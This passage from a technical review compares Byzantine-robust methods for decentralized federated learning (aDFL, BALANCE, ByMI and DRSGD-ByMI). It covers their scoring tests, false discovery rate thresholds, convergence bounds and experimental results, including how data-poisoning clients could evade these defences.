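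Systems with a server face the same ambiguity. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied training that gives more influence to clients with high losses, which lengthens their updates. Screening updates by length rejected 22.2% to 35.7% of submissions from the honest clients with the highest losses. The paper's own method also checks whether an update looks like a mixture of the updates each class would produce, and it rejected at most 9.7%. It requires a server with 20 trusted labelled examples per class.

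*FedPCA* (2025) describes another way to distinguish clients with mislabelled data from those with rare but sound data. Both kinds of data cause high losses, so the method compares each client's loss with a dispersion score. Clients with rare data have a high loss and low dispersion, while mislabelled ones have a loss that is unexpectedly high for their dispersion. aDFL, by contrast, uses only the length of the gradient.

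*Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damaged reputations, lost payments and exclusion from later projects among the harms to clients wrongly flagged as adversaries. aDFL is milder than exclusion, since a suppressed client keeps its links and receives the final model. But that model may perform poorly on the client's patients if they really differ from everyone else's.

### Clients that do not cooperate

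Wu, Wang and colleagues designed aDFL for noisy or poisoned data and leave its extension to manipulated messages to later work. This restriction is fundamental to the design because each client calculates and applies its own weight. A hospital with a faulty instrument will do this correctly, but an attacker has no reason to.

aDFL can do worse than plain averaging if biased clients ignore their weights. Suppose the twenty flipped clients train on their bad data as before but use the full learning rate, while the normal clients reduce theirs to 31%. The flipped clients' share of the total weight rises from 20% to about 44%, and the bias grows from 1.26 to 2.8. If the normal clients rescale their weights to 1, the bias returns to 1.26, the same as under plain averaging. Clients that send arbitrary parameters are even more dangerous, because aDFL still takes a plain average of neighbours' parameters.

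The method also requires every client to send a message to its listeners in every round of both stages. Wu, Wang and colleagues describe this as a limitation for large networks and propose combining the weights with several local steps between exchanges.

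## Testing for abnormal clients and cutting their links

aDFL relies on each client to reduce its own learning rate. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, instead let each client test its neighbours and stop listening to those that fail. Their method, DRSGD-ByMI, has three phases. A robust method first gives the clients a rough shared model. Each client then compares its neighbours' gradients on held-out data and cuts the incoming links from the suspicious ones. Finally, the clients train with plain averaging over the remaining links and rescale their steps to correct for the imbalance that the cuts cause.

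If the test finds every abnormal client, the last phase needs no robust rule, and the floor in the error bounds for such rules disappears.

### The error left by dropping distant models

Dropping neighbours does not by itself remove the floor. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, proposed BALANCE, in which each client decides anew in every round whom to ignore. In round $t$ of $K$, client $m$ accepts neighbour $k$'s parameter only if

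$$\|\theta_k-\theta_m\|\le h\,e^{-t/K}\,\|\theta_m\| ,$$

with $h=0.3$ in the main experiments. The limit starts at 30% of the length of the client's own parameter vector and falls to 11%. The client then averages its own parameter with the mean of the accepted ones, giving each half the weight.

For strongly convex losses, the bound on the excess loss after long training is

$$\frac1\kappa\Big(2L\sigma^2\alpha+\frac{h\,G\,\Psi}{\alpha}\Big),$$

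where $\kappa$ is the smallest curvature, $L$ the largest, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the batch noise, and $G$ and $\Psi$ limit the lengths of gradients and parameters. A smaller learning rate $\alpha$ reduces the first term and increases the second. An abnormal neighbour can stay just inside the limit and push the client a little in every round, and small gradient steps cannot undo the push. No learning rate makes the sum zero. Setting $h=0$ would remove the second term, but the client would then accept only models identical to its own. As an upper bound, the formula does not prove that an error must remain.

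The rule can also miss clients that are biased but honest. Suppose the blood marker has a true level of 50. A hospital accepts any value within about 15 units of its own at the start and within 5.5 at the end, so hospital C, whose instrument reads 2 units too high, always passes. Averaging also pulls C's parameter close to its neighbours', but the fault in its data still shows in its gradient.

### Scores that need no p-values

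The test in DRSGD-ByMI compares gradients. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed it in *ByMI* for a system with a trusted server.

A conventional test would measure how far each client's gradient lies from the centre and convert that distance into a *p-value*, the probability that a normal client would deviate at least as much. This requires knowing how the distance is distributed among normal clients. It approximately follows a chi-square distribution for a small model and a normal distribution for a large one, and it is hard to know which applies to a given number of parameters and observations.

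Qian and colleagues avoid the conversion by splitting each client's data at random into two halves. Client $k$ computes one gradient on each half, $g_k^{(1)}$ and $g_k^{(2)}$. The server computes a robust centre $\hat g$ from the first gradients and gives the client the score

$$S_k=\big(g_k^{(1)}-\hat g\big)^\top\,\Omega\,\big(g_k^{(2)}-\hat g\big),$$

where $\Omega$ rescales the coordinates and can be the identity matrix. For a normal client, both deviations are sampling noise from separate observations, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. For an abnormal client, both contain the same bias, so the score is usually large and positive.

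In the blood marker example, a normal hospital's two gradients might lie 0.1 above and 0.2 below the centre, and multiplying these gives a score of −0.02. Hospital C's might lie 2.1 and 1.9 below it, which gives 3.99. If the server used all the data in both factors, every score would be a square, so none could be negative.

The negative scores show how far chance alone can move a score. Suppose a client's neighbours have these made-up scores:

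- ten normal neighbours: −1.2, −0.8, −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4
- five abnormal neighbours: 3.1, 4.0, 5.2, 6.3 and 7.5

The client has the fifteen scores but not the labels. It counts the scores at or below $-r$ for a candidate threshold $r$. By symmetry, about as many normal neighbours should score $r$ or more by chance, so the count estimates how many normal neighbours the client would cut by mistake.

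| Threshold $r$ | Scores at or below $-r$ | Scores at or above $r$ | Estimated share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 9 | 44% |
| 0.6 | 2 | 8 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7 | 14% |
| 1.3 | 0 | 6 | 0% |

If the client tolerates 20%, the smallest acceptable threshold lies just above 0.8. It cuts seven neighbours, including all five abnormal ones.

The share of normal clients among those cut is the *false discovery proportion*, and its expected value is the *false discovery rate*. Here the true proportion is 2/7, or 29%, which is above both the estimate and the target. A false discovery rate of 20% is an average over many repetitions, so the proportion in a single run can be higher.

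Qian and colleagues add one to the count of negative scores, which makes the rule slightly stricter. The estimate at 0.9 becomes 2/7, which is too high, so the threshold rises to just above 1.2. The client cuts six neighbours, one of them by mistake. With this correction, the false discovery rate is at most the target if the normal clients' scores are exactly symmetric. Qian and colleagues also bound the excess when the scores are only nearly symmetric.

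Their experiments illustrate the problem with p-values. They divided images from three data sets among a trusted server and 149 or 124 worker machines with 400 images each, and trained a classifier with 200 parameters. A tenth of the workers had corrupted features, and the target false discovery rate was 10%. Over 500 repetitions, the score-based test with a filtering estimator, a robust mean for vectors with many entries, had a false discovery rate of 6.8% on MNIST, 7.1% on Fashion-MNIST and 5.5% on CIFAR-10. A p-value method for high-dimensional outliers had rates of 88.3%, 68.9% and 54.1%. The score-based test found every corrupted worker in 94.2%, 83.4% and 73.6% of repetitions.

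### The first two phases

Without a server, each client tests its own neighbours, and the clients compute gradients at different parameters. The warm-up phase is meant to bring these parameters close together.

Each client sets aside part of its data for the test. The clients then run a robust algorithm such as IOS on the rest for a limited number of rounds. The normal clients' models must end up close to each other, but they do not need to be accurate, because two normal clients whose data come from the same distribution have equal expected gradients at every parameter value, including a bad one.

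Each client then halves its held-out data, computes the two gradients at its current parameter, and sends both gradients and the parameter to its neighbours. Client $m$ computes its own robust centre $\hat g_m$, scores every neighbour by the formula above, and sets its threshold to

$$T_m=\inf\left\{r>0:\ \frac{\#\{k:S_{mk}\le -r\}}{\max\big(1,\ \#\{k:S_{mk}\ge r\}\big)}\le\phi\right\},$$

where $\phi$ is the target rate. It stops listening to every neighbour with $S_{mk}\ge T_m$. No client needs to know how many of its neighbours are abnormal, as it would for the trimmed mean or IOS.

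This formula omits the added one. With it, a client could cut links only if at least $1/\phi$ scores reached the threshold. At a target of 20% that means five scores, so a client with four neighbours could never cut anyone. But omitting it makes the false discovery rate at least 50%, whatever the target, in a neighbourhood that has no abnormal clients and symmetric scores. The score with the largest absolute value is positive half the time there, and the client then cuts at least one normal neighbour.

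### Rescaling after the cuts

The network starts with a symmetric, doubly stochastic mixing matrix. After the cuts, each client divides its remaining weights by their sum. Each row of the matrix then sums to one again, but the columns may not, because client $m$ may have cut client $k$ while $k$ still uses $m$'s model.

Take three fully linked normal hospitals with weights of 1/3, and suppose A wrongly cuts its link from B. The new matrix is

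$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1/2&0&1/2\\1/3&1/3&1/3\\1/3&1/3&1/3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns sum to 7/6, 2/3 and 7/6, and the influence weights are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. With plain training and a small learning rate, B's data would count half as much as A's or C's.

A client's data count in proportion to its influence weight times its learning rate, so the clients can restore equality by dividing each gradient step by the client's own influence weight. B's steps then become twice as long as the other two hospitals'. No client knows these weights at first. To estimate them, client $m$ keeps a vector $y_m$ with one entry for each client, and the clients average these vectors along with the parameters:

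$$y_m^{\,t+1}=\sum_k w_{mk}\,y_k^{\,t},\qquad \theta_m^{\,t+1}=\sum_k w_{mk}\,\theta_k^{\,t}-\frac{\alpha}{[y_m^{\,t+1}]_m}\,g_m(\theta_m^{\,t}).$$

Here $g_m$ is a gradient on a random batch of client $m$'s data, and $[y_m]_m$ is the client's own entry in its vector. If each vector starts with a 1 in the client's own entry and zeros elsewhere, $y_m^{\,t}$ is row $m$ of $W^t$, which approaches the influence weights. In the example, B's own entry is 1/3 after one round and 2/9 after two, and it approaches 1/5. With 150 clients, the vector adds only 150 numbers to each message.

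### The guarantees

Zhang and colleagues prove three results. First, with high probability, every normal client cuts its links to all its abnormal neighbours if there is enough held-out data and each abnormal client's expected gradient differs from the normal one by more than the sampling noise.

Second, the test limits false cuts. If a client has many abnormal neighbours, its false discovery proportion is at most slightly above $\phi$ with high probability. If it has fewer than

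$$\frac{1-\phi}{2\phi}(\log M)^3,$$

the theorem instead limits the number of normal neighbours it cuts to $2(\log M)^3$. With few enough false cuts, a random network in which every pair of clients has a fixed chance of a link remains *strongly connected* among the normal clients, meaning that each can still reach every other through one-way links.

Third, training on such a network has no lasting error. With $m_g$ normal clients, $K$ steps and $\alpha=1/\sqrt{m_gK}$, the average squared gradient of the normal clients' loss is at most

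$$\frac{20\{f(\tilde\theta^{\,0})-f^*\}+4w^2\|\pi\|^2\sigma^2L}{\sqrt{m_gK}},$$

once $K$ is large enough. Here $\tilde\theta^{\,0}$ is the influence-weighted average of the starting parameters, $f^*$ is a lower limit of the loss, $\pi$ is the vector of influence weights, and $w$ is the largest value of $1/[y_m]_m$ over all clients and rounds. The loss need not be convex. The bound falls to zero as $K$ grows, whereas the bounds for IOS and clipped gossip level off.

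This is an optimisation error. When the loss has a single minimum, the clients approach the oracle estimator, whose sampling error remains.

As stated, the noise part of the bound does not shrink when clients join, even though the rate $1/\sqrt{m_gK}$ improves with $m_g$. The $m_g$ influence weights sum to one, so the smallest is at most $1/m_g$. Hence $w$ is at least $m_g$, and the factor $w^2\|\pi\|^2$ in the constant is also at least $m_g$. The proof is probably loose here, because once the vectors $y_m$ have settled, each step moves the weighted average by $\alpha$ times the sum of the normal clients' gradients, and the noise in their batches does average out.

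The limits on false cuts are also too weak for the networks in the experiments, which have 150 clients and $\phi=0.2$. For these values, $2(\log M)^3$ is about 252, which exceeds the number of clients. With half of all possible links present, the connectivity theorem gives no guarantee until the network has about 5,000 clients.

### Experiments

Zhang and colleagues first simulated linear regressions on random networks of 150 clients, where each pair was linked with probability 0.5. Each client had 100 observations of 30 features, or 200 observations of 80. In one test, a fifth of the clients had data from a model with different coefficients. Except when the corruption was weakest, almost every normal client cut its links to all its abnormal neighbours, and the final loss was within $10^{-4}$ of the optimum. The false discovery proportion could be up to twice the target but stayed below 40%.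 In a second test, with altered features and shifted responses, the method worked well while fewer than 30% of clients were abnormal. Above that, some abnormal clients went undetected in some runs, and the final loss varied more.

They also trained LeNet on MNIST for 500 rounds, again with 150 clients, 30 of them abnormal. Every client had the same mix of digits and held back 200 images for the test. The warm-up lasted 30 or 100 rounds and used IOS, BALANCE or UBAR, in which a client averages the nearby models that fit its own data better than its own model does. The abnormal clients attacked in one of three ways:

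- *Corrupted images:* they mixed their images with strong random noise.
- *Corrupted gradients:* they added a large random vector to half the normal clients' average gradient.
- *Reversed gradients:* they used the negative of that average.

The table compares each robust rule, used throughout training, with the same rule used only for the warm-up. Accuracies are for models averaged over normal clients, or over the largest strongly connected part of the network after the cuts. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

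| Attack | Rule | Accuracy, rule throughout | Accuracy, with test and cuts | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | UBAR | 93.3 | 97.2 | 3.6 |
| Corrupted images | IOS | 95.2 | 97.4 | 39.9 |
| Corrupted images | BALANCE | 86.5 | 97.1 | 5.4 |
| Corrupted gradients | UBAR | 93.3 | 97.4 | 16.8 |
| Corrupted gradients | IOS | 76.3 | 96.9 | 18.7 |
| Corrupted gradients | BALANCE | 97.3 | 97.3 | 16.6 |
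| Reversed gradients | UBAR | 93.0 | 97.6 | 21.7 |
| Reversed gradients | IOS | 10.9 | 97.4 | 11.3 |
| Reversed gradients | BALANCE | 97.2 | 97.3 | 16.8 |

In all nine cases, every normal client cut all its abnormal neighbours. Accuracy after the cuts barely depended on the attack or the warm-up rule. Averaging without any defence reached 65.0%, 37.3% and 10.4% under the three attacks.

The gain over BALANCE was large only for corrupted images. Under the other two attacks, any lasting error in BALANCE lowered accuracy on MNIST by at most 0.1 points. The error was more visible in the length of the average gradient, which fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 when links were cut but stayed at 1 or more with the robust rules alone. On Fashion-MNIST, the test added between 0.3 and 1.1 points to BALANCE's accuracy.

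The low figures for IOS contrast with its strong results in Wu, Chen and Ling's experiments. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures to IOS needing the exact number of Byzantine neighbours, which varies between clients in a random network. The comparison with IOS therefore depends partly on how well its setting for this number matched each client's neighbourhood.

### When an abnormal client stays

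The experiments with other fractions of abnormal clients show that missing a single client can greatly reduce accuracy. On MNIST with 10% abnormal clients and reversed gradients, 99.9% of normal clients cut all their abnormal neighbours after an IOS warm-up, but accuracy was only 78.8%. After a UBAR warm-up, the figures were 99.7% and 78.9%. Five runs with 135 normal clients give 675 tests, so 99.9% and 99.7% correspond to one and two failed tests. Four good runs and one complete failure would give an average accuracy of about 79%.

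The rescaling probably makes such failures worse. If one normal client still takes input from an abnormal client that takes input from no other client, the abnormal client has all the long-run influence, and the normal clients' own entries $[y_m]_m$ shrink towards zero. Each client divides its steps by its own entry, so the normal clients' steps grow without limit.

Honest clients with bad data do less damage because they keep averaging with others. With corrupted images on Fashion-MNIST and 10% abnormal clients, 99.1% of normal clients cut their links to all abnormal neighbours after a UBAR warm-up, and accuracy was 83.7%. With 30% abnormal clients, 94.3% of normal clients did so, and accuracy fell to 69.0%.

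Mildly biased clients can pass the test even when it works as intended. The earlier regression has 50 features and 100 fully linked clients, each with 100 observations, half of which are used for the test. Near the true parameter, a normal client's score varies around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50}/25$, or about 0.28. An abnormal client's score averages the squared length of its gradient bias. For flipped responses this is 40, so the test finds those clients easily. If twenty clients instead share a bias of length 0.55, their scores average only 0.3, and a rough calculation suggests that the test, at a target of 20%, misses almost nine in ten of them. The final estimate is then off by about 0.10, compared with the oracle's sampling error of 0.08.

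aDFL's worst error in the same regression was about 0.11, but the two methods respond differently to more data. With 10,000 observations per client, the test detects biases a tenth as long, so its worst error falls to about 0.010 and stays close to the oracle's 0.008. aDFL's fell only to 0.055. More clients do not help the test in this way, because each client's score remains just as noisy. With 1,000 such clients of 100 observations, the oracle's error is about 0.025 and the worst error after the test is still about 0.10.

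### When a normal client is cut

In the experiments, false cuts did little harm because each client had about 75 neighbours. At a false discovery proportion of 39.9%, a client that cut all 15 of its abnormal neighbours also cut about 10 of its 60 normal ones, leaving about 50.

In a sparse network, wrongly cutting one link between normal clients can make the method fail. In the balanced line of three hospitals, suppose all three are normal and A cuts B. A then uses only its own model while B still uses A's, so A has all the long-run influence. B's own entry in its vector shrinks by about 13% a round and is near 0.0003 after 50 rounds, so its step size grows to roughly 3,000 times the base learning rate. The method needs the normal clients to stay strongly connected, and the theorem establishes this only for large, dense random networks.

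Correctly cutting an abnormal client's links can also disconnect normal clients from each other, as IOS did to A and C when B had bad records. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the normal clients stay connected when the abnormal ones are removed.

### Different data and deliberate evasion

The assumption that all normal clients share one data distribution is stricter than aDFL's requirement that they share a true parameter. In the earlier regression, one normal client's features have twice the usual standard deviation. If the warm-up ended 1.26 from the truth, as plain averaging does with twenty flipped clients, this client's gradient would differ from the other normal clients' by about 3.8, and its neighbours would cut their links to it. The cut would be permanent because the clients test only once, whereas with aDFL the client's weight recovers as the estimate improves.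 Zhang and colleagues leave data that differ between normal clients to future research.

The proofs also assume that an abnormal client's two gradients come from random halves of one corrupted data set. A client that invents its messages can exploit the threshold. In the example with fifteen neighbours, suppose the two abnormal ones with scores of 3.1 and 4.0 instead send pairs of gradients that point in opposite directions, which gives them scores of −8 and −9. The receiving client uses large negative scores to estimate how many large positive ones are due to chance, so the lowest threshold that meets the 20% target becomes 9. No neighbour reaches it, and the client keeps its links to all five abnormal neighbours. None of the attacks in the experiments uses this strategy.

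An attacker could also behave normally until the test is over. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeating the test during training, but whether this would work against clients that change their behaviour is an open question.
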